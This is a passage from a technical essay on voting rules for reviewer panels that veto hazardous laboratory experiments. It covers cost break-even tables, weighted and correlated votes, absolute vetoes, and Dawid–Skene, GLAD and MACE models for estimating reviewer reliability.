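| Vetoes out of 5 | Hazardous proposals | Safe proposals | Probability of hazard | Block if one missed hazard costs more than |
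|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 758 | 0.006% | 15,600 false blocks |
| 1 | 0.57 | 200 | 0.28% | 352 false blocks |
| 2 | 2.6 | 21 | 11% | 7.9 false blocks |
| 3 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 85% | 0.18 of a false block |
| 4 | 7.2 | 0.03 | 99.6% | 0.004 of a false block |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.0003 | 99.99% | 0.0001 of a false block |

Any veto and majority are therefore the same rule with different weights on the two errors. If a missed hazard is between 0.18 and 7.9 times as bad as a false block, the laboratory should use the majority. Between 7.9 and 352 times, it should use 2-of-5, and between 352 and 15,600 times, it should use any veto. Above 15,600 times, it should run nothing, because even five approvals leave too much risk.

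These boundaries depend on the size of the panel. With three reviewers, a lone veto justifies a block if a missed hazard is at least as bad as 35 false blocks. That threshold rises to 352 with five reviewers and about 112,000 with ten, because each extra approval is evidence against blocking. *k* should therefore change whenever the panel's size does. *Are qualified majority rules special?* similarly proves that, for groups that start with a bias towards the status quo, the best size of majority depends on that bias, the members' ability and the number of members.

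The boundaries also depend on how common hazards are. If the selector learns to avoid most hazards, so that only 0.2% of its proposals are dangerous, the figure for a lone veto among five reviewers rises from 352 to nearly 3,600. A laboratory that never updates its estimate of the hazard rate will therefore become too cautious as the selector improves.

Lower sensitivity has the opposite effect. If each reviewer catches only 50% of hazards, the break-even figure falls to 64. Four approvals from reviewers who often miss hazards are poor evidence of safety, so the one objection matters more.

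### Giving better reviewers more weight

Nitzan and Paroush (1982) studied how people with the same goal but different abilities should combine their judgements in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) state the result in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. If voters are independent, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and voter *i* is right with a known probability *p*ᵢ, a weighted majority with weights log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) makes the fewest errors. A voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so the first voter outvotes five voters like the second.

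When voters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule becomes a simple majority. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves this again for panels of language models. A veto panel needs the longer formula, which includes a hazard rate, two costs and each reviewer's two error rates. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan derived the general rule for committees in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1997), and Thomopoulos and colleagues credit Chair and Varshney (1986) with a similar rule for sensors.

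Suppose the lone veto comes from a specialist who catches 95% of hazards and vetoes only 1% of safe experiments. Her veto multiplies the odds of a hazard by 95, and the break-even figure drops from 352 false blocks to 52. A veto from a reviewer who vetoes everything has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gets a weight of zero, even if many of the experiments turn out to be hazardous. The laboratory has to estimate these rates from its records, and a single pair of rates can't describe a reviewer who knows gases well but toxicology poorly.

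Weighting votes can gain little when reviewers are similar. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) gives the example of a committee of five in which two members are wrong 35% of the time and three are wrong 20% of the time. The best weighted vote is right 90.2% of the time, against 89.0% for a simple majority. A laboratory with five similar chemists therefore loses little by weighting their votes equally, as long as it chooses *k* well.

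Yes-or-no votes also discard information. When Thomopoulos and colleagues based the central decision on the raw measurements from their four sensors, they could cut false alarms from 1.4% to 0.1% and slightly improve detection. The nearest equivalent for reviewers is the probability of harm they enter on the review form. The 0.28% assigned to a lone veto applies when the laboratory knows that somebody objected but not why. In the sealed-vessel case, the reviewer gave a 30% chance that the vessel bursts and named the gas. That is a good reason to put the probability well above 0.28%, provided the reviewer's past estimates have been roughly right.

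### What happens when reviewers share blind spots

All these figures assume that reviewers err independently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting did not reliably make panels of language-model judges more accurate, because the judges' errors were correlated. It estimates the effect with a beta-binomial model, which replaces the fixed error rate with one that varies from case to case. Under this model, reviewers tend to catch or miss the same hazards.

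With a correlation of 0.2 in the running example's model, the any-veto rule misses 0.55 hazards instead of 0.05 and blocks 162 safe experiments instead of 222. The majority rule misses 4.7 hazards instead of 3.3 and blocks 20 safe experiments instead of one. Both rules behave more like a single reviewer because the five votes now contain less independent information.

The break-even figure for a lone veto falls from 352 false blocks to 71, because four correlated approvals are weaker evidence than four independent ones. A laboratory that assumes the approvals are independent will therefore override lone vetoes too readily.

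The language models that Jain and colleagues tested show a similar pattern. If each had caught 25% of the invalid feedback independently, four or more would have objected to about 48% of it and seven or more to about 4%. The four-vote rule actually caught 30.9%, and the majority rule, which required seven objections, caught 19.2%. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but it would also arise if the models tended to make errors on the same items.

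*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the weighted rule to dependent votes by adding correlation terms for pairs of sensors, groups of three and so on. Five reviewers form ten pairs and sixteen larger groups, and the terms can differ between hazardous and safe experiments. A laboratory with 20 hazards on record could not estimate that many quantities. It could more realistically recompute the break-even figure for two or three plausible correlations.

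### How the rule changes the votes

Reviewers adapt to the voting rule, which can make the calculation wrong. Some laboratories tell reviewers to veto at the slightest doubt and then let any veto block the experiment, which counts the same caution twice. Suppose the five reviewers lower their bar for objecting until each catches 95% of hazards and vetoes 30% of safe experiments. In the simplest model of signal detection, reviewers who originally caught 70% of hazards and vetoed 5% of safe experiments could reach these new rates without getting any better at distinguishing hazardous experiments from safe ones.

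Blocking on any single veto would then stop 815 of the 980 safe experiments. Requiring a majority of these cautious reviewers would miss only 0.02 hazards and block 160 safe experiments, which is better on both counts than blocking on any single veto from the original reviewers. So majority voting can be safe if the reviewers are cautious enough, and the laboratory has to set their instructions and *k* together.

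Reviewers can also deliberately undermine the rule, even when they share the laboratory's goals. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that a badly chosen voting threshold gives committee members a reason to vote against their own opinion. When a single veto blocks an experiment, one reviewer's vote changes the outcome only if the other four approve. Suppose a reviewer has a doubt and knows that the laboratory considers a missed hazard as bad as 100 false blocks. If the other four approve, the probability of a hazard is 0.28% even given her doubt, which is below the 1% threshold for blocking, so she serves the laboratory better by not vetoing.

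With the same error costs, a majority rule gives reviewers the opposite incentive. A reviewer's vote matters only when the other four split evenly, and the probability of hazard is then 11% even if she sees nothing wrong, so she should veto anyway. Under either rule, the laboratory would train its constraint on votes that don't reflect what reviewers believe.

Under the best weighted rule this incentive disappears, because no pattern of insincere votes can produce better decisions than honest votes. That result assumes everyone agrees on the two costs, though *Committee decisions* finds that fairly similar preferences and beliefs are enough for honest voting when members are equally competent. Real reviewers may not calculate like this, but a chemist who learns that each doubt she raises cancels a colleague's experiment could well start keeping some doubts to herself anyway.

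### When nobody can state the costs

Few laboratories can say how many lost experiments would be as bad as one missed hazard. To answer, they must put an injury, a ruined instrument and a month's delay on one scale, and the people asked to do this may disagree by a factor of ten. Laboratories can also make simple mistakes. Elkan warns against economically incoherent cost tables, and a laboratory could produce one by counting the reagents it saves when it blocks a hazardous experiment but not when it blocks a safe one.

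A rough estimate of how many false blocks are as bad as one missed hazard can be enough to choose a rule. For five reviewers, 2-of-5 is the best rule anywhere between 8 and 352 false blocks per missed hazard, so people who put the figure at 20 and at 200 can use the same rule. It is probably easier to ask the person responsible for safety, "Would you give up 350 safe experiments to stop one like this?" than to ask them to put a number on a missed hazard.

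A wrong choice between neighbouring rules also does less harm than a wrong choice between distant ones. If one missed hazard is as bad as 100 false blocks, the expected harm over 1,000 proposals is equivalent to 84 false blocks for 2-of-5, 227 for any veto and 327 for majority. If it is as bad as 1,000, the totals are 270 for any veto, 638 for 2-of-5 and nearly 3,300 for majority. A laboratory unsure of this ratio should worry most about using majority when missed hazards are far worse than false blocks.

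Another way is to limit one error rate and minimise the other. Thomopoulos and colleagues do this with the Neyman–Pearson test, which fixes the rate of false alarms and maximises detection. It needs neither costs nor a hazard rate. If a laboratory can accept losing 5% of its safe experiments, the 2-of-5 rule is within the limit at 2.3%, while the any-veto rule exceeds it at 23%. Choosing 5% rather than 25% still requires a judgement about costs, but a laboratory manager can check the limit against the schedule.

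### Should some vetoes be absolute?

Some hazards could kill a technician or contaminate a building for years. For these, one can argue that a single veto should stop the run, because no number of experiments saved would justify the risk.

The strongest reason is that only one of the two errors can be undone. The laboratory can run a blocked experiment next month, after somebody has tested the chemistry on a smaller scale, but it can't reverse a death. The calculation also depends on rates that are least certain for the worst hazards, since few laboratories have seen enough of these hazards to measure the rates. A modest correlation between reviewers, or one specialist on the panel, moved the break-even figure by a factor of five or more.

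Fixed values for the two errors are also open to pressure. A team behind schedule can find reasons to lower its estimate of c_miss, whereas a rule that one veto stops an experiment leaves little to negotiate. Who bears the risk also matters. The technician standing next to the reactor may have a right to refuse, even if her colleagues want the results.

A laboratory cannot consistently treat a death as infinitely bad and still run experiments. In the example, about one in 15,600 of the experiments that all five reviewers approve is still hazardous, so the laboratory would have to block even those. An absolute veto is therefore the any-veto rule, which is the right choice when running a hazardous experiment is between 352 and 15,600 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Below that range, the rule blocks too many safe experiments.

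False blocks can also do lasting harm. A blocked experiment might have revealed a toxic by-product, or a treatment may reach patients a year late. An absolute veto also gives managers a motive to keep cautious reviewers off the panel, because each extra reviewer adds false blocks. A smaller, more agreeable panel could miss more hazards than a larger one that requires more vetoes to block an experiment.

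Much of the disagreement goes away if the absolute veto covers only a short list of hazards that the laboratory agrees in advance, such as an explosion near people or the release of a highly toxic gas. Suppose one in ten mistaken vetoes cites a listed hazard. A rule that blocks an experiment if one veto cites a listed hazard, or if any two reviewers veto it, would stop about 42 of the 980 safe experiments, compared with 22 under 2-of-5 and 222 if any single veto blocks. If reviewers always cited the listed hazard when they vetoed an experiment because of it, the laboratory would miss only 0.24% of listed hazards, the same as if any single veto blocks.

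The arrangement works only while the list of hazards stays short. A reviewer who can prevail over the others by citing a listed hazard, such as "explosion", has an incentive to cite one, so the form should require a description of the mechanism and a reference. If the share of mistaken vetoes that cite a listed hazard rose from one in ten to half, false blocks would rise from 42 to about 122.

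## Estimating each reviewer's reliability with the Dawid–Skene model

A weighted vote requires each reviewer's sensitivity and false-veto rate. A laboratory could calculate these rates directly if it knew which past experiments were hazardous, but it usually has only the votes. A similar problem arises in medicine when several people record different answers about the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the patients' true responses.

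The Dawid–Skene model treats the right answer as a *latent truth*, an unobserved fact that the votes reflect imperfectly. For a laboratory, that fact is whether a proposal is hazardous. The voters can be programs as well as people. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022), for example, uses the model to combine the outputs of several seizure detectors.

### The model for yes-or-no votes

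The prevalence, π, is the share of proposals that are hazardous. Each reviewer *j* has a sensitivity *s*ⱼ and a false-veto rate *f*ⱼ, so the model has seven parameters for a panel of three. Like the running example, the model assumes that votes are independent within the hazardous proposals and within the safe ones.

To find the probability of the votes on proposal *i*, first suppose that it is hazardous. Multiply together *s*ⱼ for each reviewer who vetoed it and 1 − *s*ⱼ for each reviewer who approved it, and call the product *H*ᵢ. Then suppose that it is safe, do the same with *f*ⱼ in place of *s*ⱼ, and call that product *S*ᵢ. The likelihood of all the votes together is

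*L* = Πᵢ [π*H*ᵢ + (1 − π)*S*ᵢ]

A reviewer who didn't vote on a proposal adds no factor to that proposal's product. As with simple counts, leaving out missing votes avoids bias only if they are missing at random.

The best-fitting numbers are the ones that make *L* as large as possible. If the laboratory knew which proposals were hazardous, it could find the numbers by counting. If it knew the numbers, Bayes' rule would give the probability that each proposal is hazardous. *Expectation–maximisation*, or EM, starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations. The expectation step uses the current numbers to calculate *h*ᵢ, the probability that proposal *i* is hazardous:

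*h*ᵢ = π*H*ᵢ / [π*H*ᵢ + (1 − π)*S*ᵢ]

The maximisation step recounts everything, treating each proposal as partly hazardous (*h*ᵢ) and partly safe (1 − *h*ᵢ). With *N* proposals, and *v*ᵢⱼ = 1 for a veto and 0 for an approval, the new numbers are

π = Σ*h*ᵢ / *N*

*s*ⱼ = Σ*h*ᵢ*v*ᵢⱼ / Σ*h*ᵢ

*f*ⱼ = Σ(1 − *h*ᵢ)*v*ᵢⱼ / Σ(1 − *h*ᵢ)

No round of EM can lower *L*, and Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". EM can still stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the estimates improves the fit but a very different set of estimates would. Running EM from several starting points and keeping the result with the highest *L* reduces this risk.

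### One round on 1,000 proposals

Suppose reviewers A, B and C vote on 1,000 proposals. The invented counts below are what three reviewers from the running example would produce on average, rounded to whole proposals. The correct estimates are therefore a prevalence of 2%, sensitivities of 70% and false-veto rates of 5%.

| Who vetoed | Proposals | Majority label | Probability of hazard after one expectation step | Probability when EM settles |
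|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 841 | Safe | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| A only | 45 | Safe | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| B only | 45 | Safe | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| C only | 46 | Safe | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| A and B | 5 | Hazardous | 59% | 54% |
| A and C | 5 | Hazardous | 59% | 53% |
| B and C | 6 | Hazardous | 65% | 62% |
| All three | 7 | Hazardous | 99% | 98% |

Majority labels are a convenient starting guess. They label 23 proposals hazardous and 977 safe, so π starts at 2.3%. Reviewer A vetoed 17 of the 23 and 45 of the 977, which gives A a sensitivity of 74% and a false-veto rate of 4.6%. B and C each vetoed 18 of the 23, for a sensitivity of 78%, and their false-veto rates are 4.6% and 4.7%. These sensitivities are too high because majority labels leave out any hazard that fewer than two reviewers vetoed.

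The expectation step then calculates the probability of hazard for each row. For a proposal that only A vetoed, the probability that it is hazardous, A caught it, and B and C missed it is 0.023 × 0.739 × 0.217 × 0.217 = 0.0008. The probability that it is safe, A vetoed it by mistake, and B and C approved it is 0.977 × 0.046 × 0.954 × 0.953 = 0.0409. Given these votes, the probability of hazard is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0409), or about 1.9%. The same calculation gives 59% when A and B both veto.

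The maximisation step adds up these probabilities over all 1,000 proposals, which gives 20.1 expected hazards. The proposals A vetoed account for 13.7 of them, so A's sensitivity falls from 74% to 68%. B's and C's sensitivities fall to 74%. All three false-veto rates rise to about 5%, and π falls to 2.0%.

After enough rounds, the estimates converge to a prevalence of 2.0%, sensitivities of 65%, 72% and 72%, and false-veto rates of 5%. These are close to the true values, although EM used only the votes.

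The final probabilities also imply that about four of the 136 lone vetoes concern real hazards, whereas majority voting labels all 136 proposals safe. The model can't identify these four because it uses only the votes, not the reasons for them. This matters most when only one reviewer can recognise the hazard. The block threshold determines whether 2.3% is enough to stop an experiment.

### Why two reviewers are not enough

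If C leaves the panel, A and B both veto 12 proposals, A alone vetoes 50, B alone vetoes 51, and neither vetoes the other 887. The estimates above fit these counts exactly, but so does an account in which A is infallible. There would then be 62 hazards, of which B caught 12, or 19%, and B would have vetoed 51 of the 938 safe proposals. An account in which B is infallible fits just as well. Collecting more votes from only A and B wouldn't show which account is correct.

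Two reviewers can produce four voting patterns, whose shares must add up to one, so the laboratory observes only three independent quantities but must estimate five: the prevalence and two rates for each reviewer. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns, which give seven independent quantities for seven unknowns.

The third reviewer helps by supplying more pairs to compare. If votes are independent given the truth, the extra frequency with which A and B veto together, beyond what chance would produce, is

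P(A and B veto) − P(A vetoes) × P(B vetoes) = (*s*_A − *f*_A)(*s*_B − *f*_B)π(1 − π)

In the example, this is 0.012 − 0.062 × 0.063 = 0.0081 for A and B, 0.0080 for A and C, and 0.0090 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the terms for B and C and leaves (*s*_A − *f*_A)²π(1 − π). How often all three veto together then determines π. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes earlier proofs that used three-way statistics like this one to identify the model when there are more than two possible answers.

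All three reviewers must be informative, meaning that each vetoes hazardous proposals at a different rate from safe ones. If C vetoed a random 5% of proposals, both products involving C would be zero, and the laboratory would effectively have only two reviewers.

Two reviewers can be enough if the proposals fall into two groups with different proportions of hazardous experiments. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, prove this for reviewers whose error rates are the same in both groups, which gives six equations for six unknowns. The idea comes from a model of diagnostic tests that Hui and Walter published in 1980, and *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) notes that the Dawid–Skene model for two classes is the same model. A laboratory might split its proposals into those above and below 100 °C. But reviewers probably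 check the hot reactions more carefully, and if their sensitivity differs between the groups, the proof no longer applies.

### How the labels can swap

The likelihood *L* doesn't depend on how the two classes are labelled. In the example, EM could report that 98% of proposals are "hazardous", and that A vetoes 5% of those and 65% of the "safe" ones. This answer has exactly the same *L* as the sensible one.

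Hanada and Futami fix the labels by requiring a designated reviewer to veto hazardous proposals more often than safe ones. A simpler version of the model gives each voter a single accuracy for both classes. For that version, *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions, such as that every voter, the average voter or one chosen voter is right at least half the time. A laboratory shouldn't require every reviewer to catch at least half the hazards on this basis, because someone who catches 40% of them and vetoes only 5% of safe experiments is still informative.

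Starting from majority labels also usually keeps EM from swapping the two classes, because the "hazardous" class starts as the proposals that most reviewers vetoed. It doesn't guarantee that the class represents hazards. If all three reviewers tend to veto expensive reactions, for instance, EM may find a class of expensive reactions, since that is what their joint vetoes have in common. The separate field for objections about cost therefore matters even more here than in a simple count.

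### Why rare hazards make sensitivity hard to estimate

If A had approved just one of the seven proposals that all three reviewers vetoed, A's estimated sensitivity would fall from 65% to 55%, and B's and C's from 72% to 68%. The false-veto rates would hardly change. Rounding the example's counts to whole proposals also affects the estimates. With exact averages, A's estimated sensitivity would be 70% instead of 65%.

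Sensitivity is hard to estimate because 1,000 proposals contain only about 20 hazards. Even if the laboratory knew which 20 they were, the estimate for a reviewer with a true sensitivity of 70% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so an estimate anywhere from 50% to 90% would be unsurprising. Not knowing which proposals are hazardous makes the estimate even less certain. The false-veto rate is estimated from the 980 safe proposals, so its standard error is only 0.7 points.

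The problem grows as the selector improves. At a hazard rate of 0.2%, the laboratory needs 10,000 proposals to see 20 hazards, and reviewers may change during that time. With language models, the change can be abrupt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes to a prompt or a different model could shift the labels by 12 to 85 percentage points. A laboratory should therefore treat an AI reviewer with a new prompt as a new reviewer.

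### Known answers, priors and pooling

The most direct remedy is to mix in proposals for which the laboratory already knows the correct verdict. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) did something similar when they paid online workers to label sounds and sights in video clips. Each batch of 20 clips included two that experts had already labelled. The researchers rejected batches in which a worker did badly on those two, then merged the remaining labels with the Dawid–Skene model.

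A laboratory could take its known hazards from accident reports and near misses, and its known safe experiments from runs it has completed many times without trouble. EM would then fix *h*ᵢ at 1 for the known hazards and 0 for the known safe experiments, and leave both out when it calculates π. Otherwise the extra hazards would make ordinary proposals look more dangerous than they are. With fifty known hazards, the standard error of a 70% sensitivity would fall to about 6.5 percentage points. The software must keep all of these test proposals from reaching the robot.

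The main weakness of testing reviewers with known hazards is that these hazards are often famous. A chemist who spots a textbook explosion may still miss an unusual by-product, so the test could overestimate the chemist's sensitivity. Changing the reagents and quantities makes a test proposal harder to recognise, but someone must then confirm that the new version is still hazardous.

A *prior* represents what the laboratory believed about a reviewer before seeing the votes. A simple version adds imaginary votes to the maximisation step, for example seven vetoes and three approvals on ten hazardous proposals. Suppose a new reviewer has seen two hazards and missed both. Plain EM would estimate this reviewer's sensitivity as zero, and a single veto from them would then set the probability that an experiment is hazardous to zero. With the imaginary votes, the estimated sensitivity is (0 + 7)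 / (2 + 10), or 58%. PyMC3's *The Dawid-Skene model with priors* shows how to build priors into the full model. The prior matters most when there are few hazards, so the laboratory should check whether its decisions change under a more pessimistic one.

Pooling estimates each reviewer's reliability using votes from all the reviewers. If A, B and C are assumed to share a single sensitivity, its estimate in the example is 69%, and the changed vote that lowered A's estimate by ten points lowers the shared one by only six. But full pooling hides real differences between reviewers. A compromise is to give each reviewer a separate rate but pull it towards the group's average, more strongly for reviewers who have seen few hazards.

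*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the general Dawid–Skene model often overfits small datasets, and it describes a version with a single accuracy per voter. That version suits vetoes poorly because it assumes that a reviewer who correctly approves 95% of safe experiments also catches 95% of hazards. Since most proposals are safe, the estimated accuracy would mainly reflect how rarely the reviewer vetoes safe experiments. Pooling the reviewers' sensitivities while estimating a separate false-veto rate for each reviewer is a much better fit for the data a laboratory has.

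### What happens when reviewers make the same mistakes

EM estimates each reviewer's reliability from the pattern of agreement among reviewers. This works if reviewers agree because they are right, but reviewers who share training, software or a source of information will also agree on mistakes. The model can only attribute agreement to the experiment's true status, so it treats those mistakes as evidence of hazard.

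This can go badly wrong. Suppose a laboratory accidentally enrols AI reviewer A twice under different names, so that the copy always votes as A does, and nothing else changes. EM starts again from majority labels, with two-against-two ties counted as safe. The 45 proposals that A alone had vetoed now have two vetoes each, and their estimated probability of hazard rises to 44% after one expectation step, 97% after two, and eventually 100%.

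At that point A and the copy appear perfect. The model counts all 62 proposals that A vetoed as hazards, though only about 14 of them are. B and C, whose true sensitivity is 70%, now appear to catch 19% of hazards. For each of the six proposals that B and C both vetoed but A approved, the estimated probability of a hazard drops from 62% to zero. Trying more starting points wouldn't help, because this is the best fit to the votes if the reviewers are assumed to be independent.

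Reviewers who overlap only partly should distort the result less, but knowing their exact error rates still wouldn't solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three language models, two of which share training data and prompt templates. A calculation that uses each model's correct error rates but assumes independence picks the wrong answer, because it counts the two similar models' agreement as two separate pieces of evidence.

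Measurements on real language models suggest that this is a serious concern for AI reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

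effective votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation]

For nine models, the formula gives the equivalent of about 2.2 independent ones. Five reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes the dependence between models to shared training data and model families. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly human chemists' vetoes of experiments are correlated, conditional on the truth.

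With at least four reviewers, the votes can reveal some of this dependence. If votes are independent given the truth, the excess joint vetoes of A and B multiplied by those of C and D should roughly equal those of A and C multiplied by those of B and D. In the panel with a copied reviewer, the product that pairs A with the copy and B with C is eight times as large as the others. This check doesn't work with three reviewers, because the model's seven parameters can usually fit the seven observed quantities exactly, whatever produced them. With only 20 hazards, the comparison would also be too noisy to reveal weak dependence.

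*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) looks for groups of dependent voters using only their votes. Its model assumes that each group's votes depend on a hidden shared opinion, which in turn depends on the truth, so several copies of one opinion count roughly once. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and AI models, continues to consider as new judgements arrive that judges may agree either because the label is right or because they share a bias. When votes are obvious duplicates, a laboratory can keep just one of them.

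None of these methods can find a hazard that every reviewer overlooks. In the example, the model implies that only about 0.6 hazards remain among the 841 proposals nobody vetoed, but this figure assumes that reviewers miss hazards independently. If nobody on the panel has heard of a certain toxic by-product, the real number could be far higher and the votes would look the same. One of the few ways to find out is to test the panel on known hazards from outside its usual experience.

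### GLAD and MACE

Some proposals are harder to judge than others, and this alone can make reviewers fail together. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives each item its own difficulty. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, write the chance that reviewer *j* judges item *i* correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θⱼ*e*^γᵢ))

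where θⱼ is the reviewer's ability and a higher γᵢ means an easier item. For a reviewer with an ability of 2, the chance is 88% when *e*^γᵢ is 1 and 62% when it is 0.25. As items become harder still, it approaches 50% for everyone.

That limit doesn't suit subtle hazards. A competent chemist who doesn't know that a reaction gives off gas will nearly always approve it, rather than approve it half the time. GLAD also gives each reviewer a single ability, so it can't represent someone who rarely objects to safe experiments but misses many hazards. According to *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026), the Dawid–Skene model allows different error rates for each class but ignores difficulty, while GLAD does the opposite. Difficulty could be added to the Dawid–Skene model, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation* describes it as unclear whether votes alone can identify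 such models.

MACE (Hovy et al., 2013) is designed for careless raters. On each vote, a reviewer either gives the right answer, with a probability *t* that measures their trustworthiness, or answers out of habit, regardless of the item. If a habitual answer is a veto with probability *g*, the reviewer's sensitivity is *t* + (1 − *t*)*g* and their false-veto rate is (1 − *t*)*g*. For a reviewer in the running example, *t* = 0.65 and *g* = 0.14 give a sensitivity of 70% and a false-veto rate of 5%.

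For yes-or-no votes, MACE can therefore describe the same reviewers as the Dawid–Skene model, except those who veto safe experiments more often than hazardous ones. Its main attraction is that *t* gives a laboratory one number to check when it suspects that a reviewer is voting on proposals without reading them. But a low *t* doesn't prove carelessness, because a conscientious reviewer working outside their field could get the same score.

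### How these methods compare with majority voting

The Dawid–Skene model's clearest recent advantage over majority voting comes from a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026). The simulation had 1,500 items, half of them positive, and 12 artificial annotators: five good, five mediocre and two who were right no more than half the time. Over 60 runs, the Dawid–Skene model recovered 88%, 94% and 97% of the true labels with three, five and seven votes per item, while majority voting recovered 81%, 87% and 91%.

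Beskorovainyi then made the annotators more likely to miss a positive than to raise a false one, like the reviewers in the running example. An annotator with 80% overall accuracy, for example, now caught 70% of the positives and rejected 90% of the negatives. The model's lead over majority voting widened to between 8.7 and 10.8 points, because majority voting can't adjust for the two kinds of error separately. In the original set-up, replacing the two bad annotators with mediocre ones narrowed the lead to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

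The simulation favours the model in ways a laboratory can't count on. The artificial annotators voted independently, as the model assumes, and there were about 750 positives rather than 20 hazards. Performance was also measured by overall accuracy, which would show no gain over majority vote in the example with reviewers A, B and C, because labelling everything above 50% as hazardous would reproduce the majority labels. For that panel, the model's advantage is that it provides probabilities, which the laboratory can compare with a block threshold well below 50%.

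Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler scheme that had been used in a real labelling system. It raised an annotator's weight by 0.1 each time they agreed with the group's decision and lowered it by 0.1 each time they disagreed, up to a maximum of 2. The scheme barely beat majority voting. Almost anyone who agreed with the group more than half the time reached the maximum, so good and mediocre annotators ended with the same typical weight. Laboratory reviewers agree on most safe experiments, so their weights would probably converge in the same way.

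On real data the differences are smaller. Wullschleger and colleagues compared majority voting, Dawid–Skene, GLAD, MACE and several models based on test theory on six datasets of human labels for which experts had confirmed the correct answers. The test-theory models, which estimate people's ability and the difficulty of items, did best on four of the six, but only narrowly beat the next-best method. The Dawid–Skene model did well on photographs of animals that look alike, where it helps to know which species each person confuses. None of the datasets involved reviewing experiments.

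The test-theory models in that study give every class the same prior probability when inferring an item's label. Copying this setting would be dangerous. With three reviewers from the running example, it would raise the probability of a hazard given a lone veto from 2.8% to 58%.

Majority voting may also be a reasonable alternative to such models. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which uses it to combine labels from eleven language models, cites earlier studies in which it beat Dawid–Skene and GLAD for groups of 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. With such groups, the more complex models can fit noise. A small laboratory with similar reviewers and few hazards has even less data to support a complex model.

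Laboratories also need probabilities that match actual frequencies, and a model can rank proposals well without providing them. Tousi and DeSouza (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation*, used 16 rules of thumb to vote on whether readings from real quantum computers were corrupted. They found that when the rules collectively flag too many readings, a Dawid–Skene model overestimates how common errors are. They rescaled the probabilities using a small set of known answers, which left the ranking unchanged. Adjusting the rules to improve the ranking made the final correction of the readings slightly worse, because that correction depended on the size of the probabilities.

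Majority voting has the same problem. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) tested how closely the confidence of several methods matched their accuracy. On 21 large datasets, one of its corrections reduced the calibration error of majority voting by 43%. If a laboratory blocks experiments at a 1% probability of hazard, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three could change its decision on every lone veto, even if the ranking is perfect.

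Wullschleger and colleagues warn that their ability scores could be biased against annotators who hold valid minority views. Similarly, a chemist who keeps vetoing experiments because of a danger that nobody else on the panel recognises will appear, from the votes alone, to have a high false-veto rate.

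## When only one reviewer can recognise the hazard

So far, all five reviewers in the running example have been equally good at spotting every hazard. Suppose instead that 20 of the 980 proposals we counted as safe are pressure hazards, such as reactions that give off gas in a sealed vessel. One reviewer, a specialist, vetoes each of these with probability 0.90. Her four colleagues don't recognise the danger, so they veto each one with probability 0.05, the same as for a safe experiment. The 1,000 proposals now consist of 20 general hazards, which each reviewer still vetoes with probability 0.70, 20 pressure hazards and 960 safe experiments.

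The any-veto rule misses a pressure hazard only if all five reviewers approve it, which happens 8% of the time (0.10 × 0.95⁴), so it catches 92%. Exactly one reviewer objects 75% of the time (0.90 × 0.95⁴ + 0.10 × 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³). A 2-of-5 rule misses those cases too and catches only 17%. A majority rule catches 1.3%, because it usually requires two colleagues to veto the same proposal by mistake along with the specialist.

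| Rule | Pressure hazards caught | General hazards caught | Safe experiments blocked, out of 960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any veto | 91.9% | 99.8% | 217 |
| 2 of 5 | 16.8% | 96.9% | 22 |
| Majority | 1.3% | 83.7% | 1.1 |
| The specialist alone, or any two reviewers | 90.1% | 97.5% | 61 |

Without the pressure hazards, 2-of-5 was the best veto threshold for a laboratory that considers a missed hazard as bad as 100 false blocks. With them, the expected harm of 2-of-5 over 1,000 proposals is equivalent to about 1,750 false blocks, compared with 385 for blocking on any veto and 308 for the rule in the last row. But the laboratory can use that rule only if it knows who the specialist is and which hazards she understands.

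### Why the Dawid–Skene model misses the specialist

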